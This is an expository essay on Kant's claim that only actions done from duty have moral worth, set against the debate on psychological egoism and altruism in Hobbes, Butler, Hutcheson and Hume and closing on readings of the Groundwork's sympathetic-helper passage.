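# Kant on desire and duty, and whether people desire the good of others for its own sake

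## Self-interest and benevolence in the debate before Kant, 1651–1759

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) held that an action has moral worth only if the person does it from duty, that is, because it is right. An action done from inclination, Kant's word for a habitual desire that arises from feeling, has none. Moral worth is the credit an action earns from its motive, so an action can lack it and still be right. In 1788 Kant went further and placed every principle that rests on a desired object under self-love. Critics reply that people often want the good of others for its own sake. A father who sits up with his sick daughter wants her to get well, and he seems to want it for her sake.

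The dispute involves an ethical question, whether a desire can be a moral motive, and a psychological one, whether all desires ultimately serve the person who has them. British writers had been arguing over the psychological question for more than a century when Kant published his main works on ethics.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the other. Suppose the father's wish is just what it seems to be. A follower of Kant can accept this and still deny that acting on the wish earns moral credit, because love for a daughter, however generous, is different from respect for what is right. Or suppose that all desires are self-serving. The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of Self-love*, an appendix to his 1751 book on the principles of morals, pointed out that people who believe this can still tell good characters from bad. One man's self-love makes him care about others and be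 useful to society, while another man cares only about his own gratification. Hume esteemed the first and despised the second, and saw no reason to stop even if both characters came from self-love.

If every human motive is ultimately self-interested, then nobody acts from duty in Kant's sense, and on his account no action has true moral worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* spells out this consequence. It therefore matters to Kant whether the self-interest theory is true, but refuting it would not by itself show that benevolent desire deserves any moral credit.

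### Ultimate desires, egoism and altruism

The psychological question depends on the difference between wanting a thing for itself and wanting it as a means. Suppose someone wants an espresso and believes that the best place to get one is the bar on Main Street. The desire and the belief together cause a new desire, to go to Main Street. That desire may combine with another belief to cause a third, and so on until the person desires an action he or she can simply take, such as standing up. These new desires are instrumental, meaning that the person has them only because he or she believes that satisfying them will lead to something else he or she wants. If the person learns that the bar has closed, the desire to go to Main Street disappears.

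Not every desire can be for something as a means to something else, or the chain of desires would go back forever or run in a circle. Some desires must be ultimate, meaning that we want something for its own sake.

Psychological egoism is the claim that all ultimate desires are for one's own good. Psychological hedonism is the form of egoism that limits these desires to one's own pleasure and freedom from pain. An altruistic desire is an ultimate desire for the good of another person, and psychological altruism is the claim that people sometimes have such desires. These are all claims about what people desire, not about whether they ought to look after themselves first.

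Egoism is a claim about people's ultimate desires. Egoists accept that people want to help each other, but they hold that each such wish comes from a further one, perhaps unnoticed, for some benefit to the helper.

May (2011) notes in *Psychological Egoism* that an egoistic desire need not be selfish. A person who wants a well-earned nap that will not inconvenience anyone wants something for himself, but nobody would call him selfish. Whether a desire is egoistic depends on whose good the person believes is at stake. May borrows a case in which a man sees someone whose hair is on fire and wants to help, without realising that he is looking into a mirror. If his desire is ultimate, it is a desire for another's good, even though the burning hair is his own.

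Egoists must show that all ultimate desires are self-interested, while their opponents need only show that some are for the good of others. One clear case of a person wanting another's good for its own sake is therefore enough to refute egoism. If a man takes his heel off somebody's gouty toe because he ultimately wants that person to be better off, egoism is false, even if he is self-interested for the rest of his life.

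Refuting egoism does not establish altruism, because some ultimate desires may be for nobody's good. An old example is revenge. A person who wants an enemy to suffer does not want the enemy's good, and may not be after any good of his own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism* concedes that whether people ever want such harm ultimately is a harder question. May takes another example from the philosopher Bernard Williams: a madman who wants a chimpanzees' tea party to take place in the cathedral. He does not expect to enjoy it, and might even provide for it in his will. If he wants the party for its own sake, he has an ultimate desire that concerns nobody's welfare, which makes egoism false without making altruism true.

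The desire to do one's duty, an important example for anyone interested in Kant, can be neither egoistic nor altruistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* describes a man who borrows a book, promises to return it within a week, and does so because he promised, not to do the lender any good. His motive is moral but not altruistic. If keeping his word is what he ultimately wants, he is a counterexample to egoism but gives no support to altruism. "Desire" here means any state of mind that moves a person to act, including a sense of duty, whereas Kant's "inclination" is much narrower. Egoism and altruism would therefore both be false if people ultimately cared only about their own good and their duty.

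Another source of confusion is that people often have several motives at once. A driver slows down near a playground because she cares about the children and also because she does not want to be charged with reckless driving. Someone might conclude from such cases that no good deed is ever wholly free of self-interest. That doctrine is weaker than egoism and could be true even if egoism is false, since it allows that the driver cares about the children as well as herself. An egoist must show that her concern for the children is itself self-interested, because finding a selfish motive behind a kind act does not rule out an unselfish one.

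### Lincoln and the piglets

May retells a story about Abraham Lincoln that shows how hard it is to tell from people's behavior whether they desire the good of others for its own sake. Lincoln was supposedly arguing that all people are ultimately self-interested when he broke off to save some piglets from drowning. His companion thought Lincoln had just refuted himself. Lincoln disagreed. He said he would have had no peace all day if he had left the old sow worrying over her young, and explained, "I did it to get peace of mind, don't you see?"

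If Lincoln was right about himself, his desires ran in this order:

- ultimate desire for peace of mind → belief that leaving the piglets would destroy it → desire that the piglets be safe → rescue → peace of mind

His companion would draw the order differently:

- ultimate desire that the sow and her piglets be well → belief that pulling the piglets out will help them → desire to pull them out → rescue → peace of mind

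An onlooker would see the same things in the egoist's and the altruist's versions. Lincoln stops, wades in, and feels better afterwards. He also wants the piglets to be safe in both versions. In the egoist's, he wants this as a means to his own peace of mind. In the altruist's, his desire for their safety is ultimate, or follows directly from an ultimate desire, and peace of mind is a by-product. The argument would be the same if the beneficiaries were people instead of pigs.

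So Lincoln's feeling better is no evidence for his theory. His saying that he acted in order to feel better doesn't settle the matter either, since people can be wrong about their own motives. To tell the two accounts apart, we would need to know what Lincoln would have done if he could have had peace of mind more easily, for example if he had been certain of forgetting the sow within a minute of leaving. On the egoist's account he would then have had no reason to get muddy, but on the altruist's account he still would, because the piglets would still drown. From 1981 the American psychologist Daniel Batson designed laboratory experiments around this kind of difference.

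Lincoln might also have thought that he had a duty to prevent pointless suffering, and acted on that. Or he might have wanted to be the one who relieved the sow, and it is unclear whether that desire is for his own good or for hers. Philosophers who have looked at such cases conclude that the line between egoistic and altruistic desires is a little vague.

### Hobbes on gifts

The modern debate begins with *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes's work on the basis of political authority. His most quoted remark on the question comes from a discussion of gratitude: "no man giveth but with intention of good to himself." Hobbes argued that a gift is a voluntary act and that the object of every voluntary act is the agent's own good, so the giver must be aiming at his own good.

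In the preceding chapter, where he distinguished gifts from contracts, Hobbes listed the goods a giver might seek. The giver may hope to gain the friendship or service of the recipient or of the recipient's friends. He may want a reputation for charity or magnanimity, or a reward in heaven. Or he may give "to deliver his mind from the pain of compassion." This last motive is the most sophisticated on the list. Hobbes accepted that the sight of suffering hurts people, and he explained this kind of giving as a way to stop their own hurt.

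Hobbes relied heavily on the premise about voluntary acts in *Leviathan*. He used it to argue that there are rights nobody can give away. A man cannot give up his right to resist someone who comes to kill him, because he could not be aiming at any good to himself by giving it up. If he seems to have done so, he must have misunderstood his own words. Hobbes also used the premise to explain why ingratitude is dangerous. If givers saw that they would get nothing back, benevolence and trust would never begin, and people would remain in a state of war.

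Much depends on this premise, but May remarks that neither Hobbes nor Jeremy Bentham, the later English philosopher who held that pain and pleasure govern all human conduct, offered much argument for the view. The premise is also ambiguous. If "his own good" means only whatever the agent is trying to bring about, the premise is easy to defend, but it allows for a giver whose aim is another person's happiness. If it means the agent's own welfare, the premise rules out such a giver, and Hobbes needs to give a reason for believing it. Because of passages like this, scholars can still disagree about how far, if at all, Hobbes was an egoist.

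A remark in the English version of Hobbes's earlier book *De Cive* suggests that he meant something substantial. He wrote that people do not by nature seek society for its own sake, but for the honour or profit they get from it: "these we desire Primarily, that Secondarily." This is very nearly the modern distinction between ultimate and instrumental desires. But the remark is about the desire for company, and a man might seek company for profit while wanting his children's happiness for its own sake.

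Hobbes's friend John Aubrey recalled in *Brief Lives*, his collection of biographical sketches, that an infirm old man once begged from Hobbes in the Strand in London. Hobbes looked at him "with eyes of pity and compassion" and gave him sixpence. Jasper Mayne, a clergyman standing by, asked whether Hobbes would have done this if Christ had not commanded it. Hobbes said yes, because it pained him to consider the old man's miserable condition, and the alms, in giving the old man some relief, "doth also ease me."

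Hobbes's answer is the one Lincoln gave two centuries later, and it has the same gap. In the story, which Aubrey filed under "Charity", Hobbes reported that he was in pain and that giving relieved it. He did not report, and perhaps could not have known, that he would have been just as content to ease his pain by crossing the street and thinking about something else. His word "also" leaves room for two effects, the beggar's relief and his own, but does not show which he wanted for the sake of the other.

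### Hutcheson's honest farmer

Francis Hutcheson, an Irish philosopher who later taught at Glasgow, made the first sustained eighteenth-century reply that matters for Kant. According to Liberty Fund's *Hutcheson's Moral Philosophy*, he wrote his *Inquiry into the Original of our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue* (1725) in reaction to Bernard Mandeville's *Fable of the Bees*, a book notorious for its sceptical moral teaching.

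Hutcheson appealed to ordinary people's knowledge of themselves. An honest farmer, he wrote, will say if asked that he works for his children's preservation and happiness and loves them "without any design of good to himself." He also wrote that children take the side of kindness in the stories they hear as soon as they understand language, before anyone has instructed them to.

Hutcheson saw an obvious reply to his example of the farmer. An egoist might say that children come from our own bodies and resemble us in body and mind, so in loving them we love only our own likeness. The reply has some merit, since people do feel more for those who resemble them, but it is a weak defence of egoism. The farmer does not believe that he exists in two bodies. If the claim is instead that his sense of where he ends and his son begins has blurred, May objects that we would expect this to show in his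 behaviour. Yet the farmer gives his son bread because his son is hungry, and he knows that his son is the one who will eat it.

The farmer's testimony is some evidence against egoism, but egoism in its interesting form is a claim about motives that people may not notice. Much psychological research has found that people report unreliably on the causes of their own behaviour. There is also testimony in favour of egoism, which should count if the farmer's does. Lincoln examined his own motives and found only a wish for peace of mind, and at least one recent philosopher has defended egoism by introspection.

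### Butler on self-love and the particular affections

Joseph Butler was an Anglican clergyman who preached at the Rolls Chapel in London and published fifteen of his sermons in 1726. They contain the arguments later philosophers have most often used against egoism.

In the opening sermon, *Upon the Social Nature of Man*, Butler treated the existence of good will as "a mere question of fact or natural history." He thought abstract reasoning could not settle it, so one had to consult inward experience, observe what people do in varied circumstances, and listen to what mankind reports. Any affection whose end is the good of another, however brief or narrow, would show that there is benevolence in human nature.

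In a long note, Butler attacked a theory he found in Hobbes's *Human Nature*, that apparent good will is really a love of power and a delight in exercising it. He pointed out that people often wish someone a good that they know they cannot provide, and are glad when a third person provides it. Love of power does not explain this, since the well-wisher has exercised no power. People also prefer to help one person over another when helping either would display exactly as much power. And if the theory were true, cruelty should please in the same way as kindness, since both are exercises of power, and the mind should be indifferent to whether it makes someone happy or miserable. Butler regarded this as absurd. His argument is good because each case separates two motives that usually occur together, but it counts against only one egoistic explanation of good will. The person who rejoices at a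 friend's luck may still be after the pleasure of rejoicing.

Butler's more famous discussion is in his eleventh sermon, *Upon the Love of Our Neighbor*, where he divides human motives into self-love and the "particular affections". Self-love is the general desire for one's own happiness. Creatures who can reflect on their interests have this desire, and it leads them to pursue external things only as means to happiness. The particular affections are desires for particular things outside oneself, and they "rest in the external things themselves". Hunger is a desire for food, ambition for honour, resentment for the harm of an enemy, and benevolence for the good of a neighbour.

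The opening sermon illustrates the division with two examples. One man rushes to certain ruin to gratify a present desire, and nobody would call that self-love. Another works for a great reward without knowing what it will be. He has no particular object in view, so no particular appetite can be moving him, and he is acting out of a general concern for his own good. If both cases are possible, there are at least two kinds of motive.

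Butler used this division to answer an argument that still tempts students, that because whatever I do voluntarily I do from some desire of mine, I am always serving my own desires and so am always self-interested. Butler agreed that love of one's neighbour is as much one's own affection as self-love is. But if that makes an affection a form of self-love, he replied, then every possible action comes from self-love by definition, and we need new words for the difference between a man who coolly calculates his advantage and one who ruins himself for a friend. C. D. Broad, whom May quotes, made the same reply in the twentieth century when he wrote that every impulse belongs to a self, but its object need not be that self's happiness. My wish that you recover, for example, is my own desire, but its object is your recovery.

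According to a related argument, which appeals to satisfaction rather than ownership, people are satisfied when they get what they want, so satisfaction must be what they were after all along. This confuses two meanings of "satisfaction". A desire is satisfied, like a condition in a contract, when the thing desired comes about, whereas a person is satisfied when he or she feels content. Everyone who acts on a desire is trivially trying to satisfy it in the first sense, but it doesn't follow that they want the feeling of contentment. If Mother Teresa ultimately wanted the sick to be better off, then wanting that desire satisfied was simply wanting the sick to be better off.

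A person's desire can be satisfied without her feeling any satisfaction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on altruism describes a parent who wants her young children to prosper as adults, long after she is dead, and who sets aside money for them that she could use herself. If they prosper, her desire is satisfied, but she will never know it and will feel nothing. The entry uses this example against an argument, with roots in Plato, that all desire is like hunger and that a hungry person really wants only the feeling of being full. That may be true of hunger, but it is not true of the parent's desire.

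An egoist can reply that the parent signs the papers for the comfort she feels today. But she has only a faint hope that the money will do any good, so signing gives her little comfort, and it is odd that she would give up so much for it. This shows that egoism does not follow from the idea of desire alone, though it does not prove that she is an altruist.

### Does pleasure presuppose another desire?

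So far Butler had only blocked arguments for egoism. Many readers have thought that he also refuted the view, or at least its hedonistic form. Broad thought Butler had finished the theory off so completely that people who read him today may wonder why he bothered to attack it. In the passage in question, Butler wrote that people could enjoy eating food no more than swallowing a stone if they did not have an appetite for the one and none for the other. The pleasure depends on a prior appetite, and the object of that appetite is food.

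In 1998 the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson named this argument "Butler's stone" and set it out in steps, which May reports. In slightly simpler words:

1. People sometimes feel pleasure.
2. Whenever they do, it is because they wanted some external thing and believe that they have got it.
3. Therefore psychological hedonism is false.

If pleasure comes only from getting things one already wanted, then people must want things other than pleasure, and pleasure is a by-product of getting them. Butler also concluded that a person with no desire except self-love could not be happy, because nothing he got could please him.

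Sober and Wilson reject the argument for two reasons. The less serious is that premise 2 is false as stated. Sugar tastes pleasant even to someone who did not want any. Someone with a headache wants it to stop, and the relief does not depend on having already wanted something else. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian moral philosopher, had already complained that Butler overstated his case.

The serious trouble is that the conclusion does not follow. Grant that pleasure in eating always requires a desire for food. Then the order of events is:

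- desire for food → eating → pleasure

Hedonists have no quarrel with this. They only want to add something at the front:

- ultimate desire for pleasure → desire for food → eating → pleasure

The longer chain contains everything in the shorter one, so Butler could infer from the pleasure that there was a desire for food, but not that this desire was ultimate. Hedonism is a claim only about ultimate desires. The same goes for benevolence. If I am pleased at your recovery, I may well have wanted you to recover, but my pleasure does not show that I wanted it for any reason other than being pleased.

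The conclusion does follow if the premise includes the missing word, so that whenever helping another benefits me, this is because I had an *ultimate* desire for something other than my own benefit. But no egoist will accept that premise, since it more or less states that egoism is false. It is also too strong, because it rules out helping others purely for what one can get, which people surely do sometimes.

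The objection also applies to Lincoln. One might reply to him that he could not have lost his peace of mind over the sow unless he already cared about her. Even if that is true, he may have cared about her only as one cares about a dripping tap, as the source of a discomfort he wanted to end.

The part of Butler's stone that survives is a valuable defensive point. Egoists cannot establish their view just by observing, as they often do, that helping feels good. The good feeling is as consistent with a desire for another's welfare as with a desire for the feeling itself, and in many cases it looks more like a by-product than a goal.

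Butler's hearers thought that self-love and love of one's neighbour were naturally opposed. In the sermon, he wanted to persuade them that benevolence is no more opposed to self-love than ambition or love of the arts is, and that it is at least as good a route to happiness. For that purpose, it is enough that benevolence is one particular affection among others.

If "disinterested" means only that an affection aims at something other than one's own happiness, then hatred can be disinterested too. A man who ruins himself to destroy an enemy is as disinterested as one who does so to save a friend. Butler openly accepted this, and added that anyone who objects to calling virtue disinterested must object equally to calling vice disinterested. Being disinterested is therefore not enough to make a desire morally good, and some further reason is needed to explain why benevolence deserves credit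 and revenge does not.

Butler's account of virtue included conscience, the capacity to reflect on one's motives and approve or disapprove of them. A parent's love for a child leads to care for the child, and the thought that such care is right makes the love steadier and carries the parent through more hardship. Although Butler rejected egoism as an account of what moves people, he made a concession to self-love that Kant would never have made. He held that when we sit down "in a cool hour", we cannot justify any pursuit to ourselves until we are convinced that it will make us happy or at least not harm our happiness.

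### Hume and the burden of proof

Hume took up the subject a quarter of a century after Butler and began by separating two doctrines. The first is that all benevolence is hypocrisy, a disguise people wear to take advantage of each other. Hume thought that only someone with a corrupted heart, or a very hasty observer, could believe this. The second is that people's friendship and public spirit are sincere but are modifications of self-love, though people don't know it. Hume treated this doctrine with respect. He named Hobbes and John Locke as modern philosophers who held it and remarked that both had lived irreproachable lives.

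Hume's main argument was that the burden of proof lies with those who claim that all passions are selfish. Even the most careless observer sees what appear to be compassion, gratitude and friendship, and common language distinguishes them from the selfish passions. Hume held that we should accept this appearance until somebody finds a hypothesis that explains it away. He thought that all attempts had failed, and that they appealed to people because of a "love of simplicity" that has caused much bad reasoning in philosophy.

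Hume argued that later attempts to reduce benevolence to self-interest were unlikely to succeed. He thought a complicated train of reasoning was too feeble to produce a strong emotion, so the passions were unlike physics, where a hidden explanation is often better than the obvious one. He allowed that people often hide their main motive from themselves, because vanity makes them suppose that another motive is stronger. But he denied that a motive had ever stayed hidden because it was too intricate to notice. A man who has lost a friend and patron may flatter himself that his grief is all generosity when some of it is for the lost patronage. But if the friend had depended on him, Hume thought that tracing his grief to a subtle calculation of interest was like supposing that the tiny wheels of a watch could pull a loaded wagon.

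Hume also argued that animals show kindness to their own species and to ours, and that nobody suspects them of scheming. He asked what interest a mother could have in view when she ruins her health nursing a sick child, then dies of grief after the child's death has freed her from that labour.

These cases are a serious problem for any egoist who imagines people calculating their advantages, but less of one for Hobbes's egoist, who gives sixpence to stop a pain. Wanting a pain to stop takes no subtle reasoning, and the mother's anguish at her child's suffering was surely severe. Nursing the child was bad for her, but egoism is a claim about what people think is good for them, and she may have misjudged. Sober and Wilson are much stricter than Hume about the burden of proof. May reports that they think nobody may simply trust common sense on an empirical question. That seems too harsh. Common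 sense can set the starting point, though no more than that, and Hume was right that an appeal to simplicity is not enough to move us from it.

Hume's last argument extends one of Butler's. Hunger makes us desire food itself, and the pleasure of eating can then become the object of a second, self-interested desire. Mental passions work the same way. A person with no vanity takes no delight in praise, and someone who is not angry does not care about punishing an adversary. In each case, we must have an original passion for the thing before we can enjoy it or pursue it for enjoyment. Hume sees no reason why benevolence should be different. We may first desire another's happiness, find that its fulfilment pleases us, and afterwards pursue it from both motives.

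The added claim, that desire comes before pleasure, raises some difficulty for the hedonist's longer chain, in which people want food because they believe that eating will give them pleasure. If food pleases only those who already want it, people must have wanted food before they learned that it pleases. The hedonist's easiest reply is that some things, such as sugar, please without any prior desire. An infant tastes something sweet, likes it, and wants more. The sight of a happy face may work in the same way, but that is a question about infants that Hume had no means of answering.

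Hume claimed less here than his tone suggests. He asked "where is the difficulty in conceiving" that benevolence might be an original passion, and saw none. Everyone admits, he argued, that people pursue vengeance with no thought for their own ease or safety, and it would be a "malignant philosophy" to accept this of hatred but not of friendship. His argument shows that altruistic desire is possible and even likely, but not that any particular kindness came from such a desire.

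By the end of the 1750s, most of the leading British moralists agreed with Hume that human motives are sometimes truly altruistic. They included Adam Smith, whose *Theory of Moral Sentiments* came out in 1759. Kant was reading some of these moralists in Königsberg. Walschots (2024), in *Kant and Hutcheson on the Psychology of Moral Motivation*, cites Ludwig Borowski, a former student and early biographer, who remembered Kant telling his classes to study Hutcheson and Hume carefully. In the 1760s Kant wrote that Shaftesbury, Hutcheson and Hume had got furthest in the search for the first principles of morality, though their attempts were "incomplete and defective". Hutcheson had the most lasting influence on him on moral questions. When Kant classified rival moral theories in 1788, he named Hutcheson, not Hume, as the representative of those who base morality on feeling.

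## Kant in 1785: why helping from sympathy has no moral worth

Kant's argument about sympathy takes up only a few pages in the first section of the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, published in 1785. Scholars cite these pages by volume and page of the standard German edition of Kant's works, which the German Academy began to issue in 1900. Most translations print the numbers in the margin. The sympathetic helper appears at 4:398 (volume 4, page 398).

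In Section I, Kant starts from moral judgments he expects his readers to share and looks for the principle behind them. He does not try to prove there that people have duties. In his examples, he tells us what moved each person and asks what we think of the action. The American philosopher Korsgaard (2012), in *Introduction to the Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, stresses that these examples are not evidence about how people behave.

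### The good will

Section I opens by claiming that only a good will is good without qualification. Intelligence, courage, wealth and health can all serve bad ends. In Thomas Kingsmill Abbott's translation, *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, Kant writes that a villain's coolness makes him more dangerous and also "more abominable in our eyes." Kant accepts that people want health and happiness for their own sake, but he holds that the value of these things depends on the will of the person who has them.

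A good will keeps its value even if it achieves nothing. Korsgaard imagines a man who hurries to rescue an enemy at considerable risk to himself, but fails and perhaps dies. We still honour him because of his reason for acting, and we would feel quite differently if we learned that he had expected a reward and had no idea of the risk. Kant adds that a good will involves using every means in our power, not just wishing.

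Kant backs this up with an argument about the purpose of reason. If our natural purpose were only to be happy, instinct would have served it better, so reason must exist to produce a good will. This argument relies on the doubtful assumption that every organ is the best possible instrument for its purpose, but Korsgaard treats the argument as a supplement that Kant's main case can do without.

### From the shopkeeper to the cold man

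Kant examines duty to find the principle of a good will. A good will is subject to duty in creatures like us, who also have desires that can oppose it.

Kant first sets aside right actions that people do only for some further advantage. A shopkeeper in a busy town charges everyone the same price, even a child. He is honest with his customers because he wants a good business and needs to be honest to have one. We don't suppose that he charges them all the same because he loves them.

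The shopkeeper is an easy case. Kant says at 4:397 that it is much harder to tell duty from inclination when a person has an "immediate inclination" to the right action, meaning that he wants to do it for its own sake.

Kant holds that people have a duty to stay alive, and almost everyone also wants to. Most people take anxious care of themselves, which accords with duty, but they do not do it because it is their duty, so their maxim has no moral content. Suppose instead that misfortune and hopeless grief have made a man wish for death. If he stays alive because he thinks he ought to, his maxim has moral content.

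Kant's next example, the most disputed one, is of people so sympathetic by nature that they "find a pleasure in spreading joy around them." They help "without any other motive of vanity or self-interest," and delight in the satisfaction of others "so far as it is their own work." Kant says that what they do is right and amiable and deserves praise and encouragement, but that it does not deserve esteem and has "no true moral worth."

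Kant then supposes that grief clouds this helper's mind and extinguishes his sympathy. He still has the means to help others, but he is too absorbed in his own troubles to be moved by theirs. He tears himself out of this numbness and helps them simply from duty, without any inclination. Kant says that his action now has genuine moral worth for the first time.

Kant's last example is an honest man who never had much sympathy. He is cold by temperament and indifferent to the sufferings of others, perhaps because he bears his own patiently and expects everyone else to do the same. Kant remarks that he would not be nature's worst product. If he helps from duty, he gives himself a far higher worth than a good-natured temperament could have given him. Kant is comparing a character with a temperament, and he does not say that a warm-hearted man who helped from duty would have any less worth than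 this one.

The next example, at 4:399, shows more clearly than the others which actions Kant thinks have moral worth, though accounts of these pages often leave it out. A man with gout can choose to enjoy what he likes and suffer for it later, because the pleasure is certain and the benefits of health are not. Kant thinks people have an indirect duty to look after their own happiness, since misery tempts them to do wrong. If the general wish to be happy does not move the man to look after himself, but he does so from duty, his conduct has moral worth.

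For Kant, a man can earn moral worth by taking care of himself from duty, while another earns none by taking care of his neighbours from sympathy. A critic who shows that sympathy is unselfish therefore hasn't answered Kant's 1785 argument, which doesn't depend on whether an action is selfish.

### Does the helper have an altruistic desire?

Hobbes, Butler and Hume had argued about whether anyone wants the good of others for its own sake. Kant seems to say here that some people do. His helper wants to help for its own sake, not for profit or reputation. But helping gives him pleasure, and a hedonist will say that he really wants the pleasure.

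Korsgaard, in *The Argument of Foundations I* (1989), calls this reading of Kant misguided. She argues that if every inclination aimed at the person's own pleasure, the sympathetic man would be just like the shopkeeper, and Kant would have had no reason to distinguish them. On her account, the sympathetic man helps for the sake of helping. He has made helping his purpose because he enjoys it, but the pleasure is not his purpose. Similarly, a keen chess player plays because she enjoys chess, but when she studies the board she is looking for a way to win.

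This is convincing, but it doesn't show that the helper has an altruistic desire. He delights in the contentment of others so far as it is his own work. Butler had noticed that people are often glad when somebody else does their friend a good turn, but Kant doesn't say whether his helper would be. The desire to be the one who spreads joy is hard to classify, as is the wish to be the one who relieved the sow in the Lincoln story.

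Two remarks elsewhere in the book make it harder to count Kant among those who believe in altruistic desire. In a note to Section II, he defines inclination as the dependence of desire on sensation, and says that someone who acts from interest cares about the object of the action "because it is pleasant to me." At 4:400 he allows that I can sometimes love another person's inclination, but only in the sense that I regard it "as favourable to my own interest." Neither remark commits him to hedonism, but both describe inclination by its bearing on the person who has it. In 1785 Kant granted the helper a desire with no ulterior purpose, but did not ask whose good it was ultimately for. Three years later he placed all such inclinations under self-love.

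Kant also chose a cheerful example, a man who enjoys his own good works. The father who sits up with his sick daughter is not spreading joy and may get no pleasure from the night at all, so Kant's description does not fit him. But if the father's wish that she get well is an inclination, Kant's argument still has to cover it.

### Luck, honour and the command to love

In the Preface (4:390), Kant gives his main reason for denying moral worth to an unselfish wish to help. If a person does the right thing for some reason other than its being right, he writes, the action's agreement with morality is "only very contingent and uncertain." A motive that is not moral will sometimes lead to right actions, but often to wrong ones. He makes the same point about the love of honour, which he says deserves praise when it happens to lead to something right and useful to the public.

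Sympathy can be missing when someone needs help, as it was when the man was grieving, or it can lead to the wrong action. An examiner who cannot bear a medical student's disappointment may pass someone who is not fit to treat patients. On another day, the same sympathy might move him to sit with a frightened stranger. Kant would say that he then does the right thing because of the circumstances, since his motive did not depend on whether the action was right.

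Hare (2011), in *Kant, the Passions, and the Structure of Moral Motivation*, reports that his students often object to the passage on sympathy. He argues on their behalf that if Kant means duty is more reliable, experience may well contradict him, because people who enjoy making others happy can be steadier than people who act only from conscientiousness. This would be a serious objection if Kant were only comparing how often each motive leads people to do right, and Kant offers no evidence on that. But the luck argument is about what a person would have done. It applies even to a man whose sympathy happens never to lead him astray, because he would have done wrong if sympathy had moved him to.

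The argument has less force against duty itself. A conscientious man may be mistaken about his duty, and his devotion to it will then lead him to do wrong. Kant leaves little room for this, since he says at 4:404 that ordinary people, with his principle as their compass, can tell right from wrong in every case that comes up. Anyone less confident than Kant must admit that the dutiful man also needs some luck. But he has at least asked whether his action is right, which a man moved by sympathy alone has not done.

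Kant thought well of honour, so he was not insulting sympathy by ranking it with the love of honour. Korsgaard notes that he elsewhere called honour a "simulacrum" of morality. She thinks the two are alike because a man of honour obeys certain strict rules for their own sake. Going beyond what Kant wrote, she suggests that sympathy resembles morality too, because it is a response to the humanity in other people.

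Kant's remaining reason comes from the Bible, which commands us to love our neighbour and even our enemy. Since nobody can feel affection on command, Kant concludes that the command must be about practical love, which means helping people out of duty, even when one has a strong aversion to doing so. He contrasts this with "pathological" love, which depends on feeling and not on the will. The term does not imply illness here.

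This is a good account of what morality can demand of us, but a weaker reason for denying worth to sympathy, since we might give someone credit for a generous feeling that nobody had a right to demand. Korsgaard reports an objection from the British philosopher W. D. Ross that we cannot choose to produce a motive in ourselves at a moment's notice, whether it is an ordinary desire or the sense of obligation. If Ross is right, the argument also applies to duty, because nobody can command us to act from it.

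Korsgaard answers that Ross thinks of the sense of duty as one more desire, which a person might happen to lack. The eighteenth-century rationalists held instead that anyone who sees that an action is right already has a motive to do it. Kant needs something similar, and his account of respect is meant to supply it.

### The three propositions

Kant sums up his analysis of duty in three propositions, but he labels only the second and third and never says what the first is. According to a translator's note to the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, it is presumably the claim that an action has moral worth only if the person does it from duty. Schönecker (2012), in *Once Again*, proposes instead that the first proposition is that an action from duty is an action from respect for the moral law. He defends this reading against Henry Allison, who objects that Kant does not, and could not,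 introduce respect so early in the text.

The dispute matters because Kant says that the third proposition, which is about respect, follows from the other two. If neither of those mentions respect, it is hard to see how the third could follow from them. Schönecker's proposal removes this difficulty, but he has to find respect in a discussion where Kant had not yet used the word.

According to the second proposition, an action from duty gets its moral worth from its maxim and not from its purpose. Korsgaard explains how the examples lead to this. The sympathetic man and the person who helps from duty have the same purpose, which is to help. The dutiful person aims at this directly and does not treat the needy as only an occasion for doing her duty. Since only her action has moral worth, the difference must lie in why they adopted that purpose. He chose to help because he wanted to, while she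 chose to help because she thought that the needs of others made a claim on her.

Another of Korsgaard's examples shows how a maxim differs from its parts. I do nothing wrong if I keep my own weapon because I want it. If I keep your weapon because I want it, I do wrong, but if I keep it because you have gone mad and may hurt someone, I do right. Neither the purpose of having a weapon I want nor the act of keeping yours is wrong by itself, so the greedy maxim is wrong because of how it combines them.

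If two people have the same purpose and only one of their actions has moral worth, then a good purpose is not enough for moral worth, but it does not follow that the purpose contributes nothing. Kant also argues at 4:401 that other causes could have produced the same effects, including the happiness of others, without a rational will. This is true of the effects, since a good harvest also makes people happy. But the sympathetic man aims at other people's happiness, which a harvest does not do. Kant would have to reply that aiming at another's happiness does not require a rational will either. He could have cited Hume, who thought that animals show kindness. In Kant's view, only a rational being can act on the thought of a law.

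From this he concludes, as his third proposition, that duty is "the necessity of acting from respect for the law." Kant expected readers to complain that he was taking refuge in an obscure feeling. He admits in a note that respect is a feeling, but says that reason produces it, whereas other feelings come from outside influences. When I recognise something as a law for me, I am aware that my will is subject to it. Respect is the law's effect on me, not the source of its authority. Kant compares respect with fear, because we are subject to the law whether or not it suits our self-love, and with inclination, because we impose the law on ourselves.

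Kant still has to say which law he means. He has set aside every result that a person might desire, so he thinks only the idea of law in general is left. He concludes that I should act only on a maxim that I could also will to become a universal law. A man who makes a false promise to get out of trouble fails this test, because if everyone did the same, nobody would believe promises.

The test applies differently to helping, which Kant takes up in Section II. We can imagine a world in which nobody helps anyone, but Korsgaard explains that we cannot rationally will it, since we all have purposes for which we may need others' help. A person who treats her own needs as a reason for others to help her must treat their needs as a reason for her to help them. The merely sympathetic man has not thought this through, so Korsgaard calls his motive shallower than the dutiful person's, though both really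 want to help.

### What it means to exclude inclination

In Abbott's translation, Kant writes at 4:400 that an action done from duty "must wholly exclude the influence of inclination." The more recent *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* has "entirely to abstract from" instead of "wholly exclude." The German verb is *absondern*, to separate off. Kant's requirement could mean any of the following:

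- The person has no inclination to do the action.
- The person may have such an inclination, but it is not what moves him.
- Inclination may help to move him, as long as the principle he acts on does not get its authority from inclination.

Kant says that the grieving man's action has moral worth "for the first time", and many readers have taken him to mean that an action has moral worth only if the person has no inclination to do it. On that reading, helping neighbours one is fond of can never have moral worth. Richard Henson and Barbara Herman later disagreed about how far the remark applies beyond this case.

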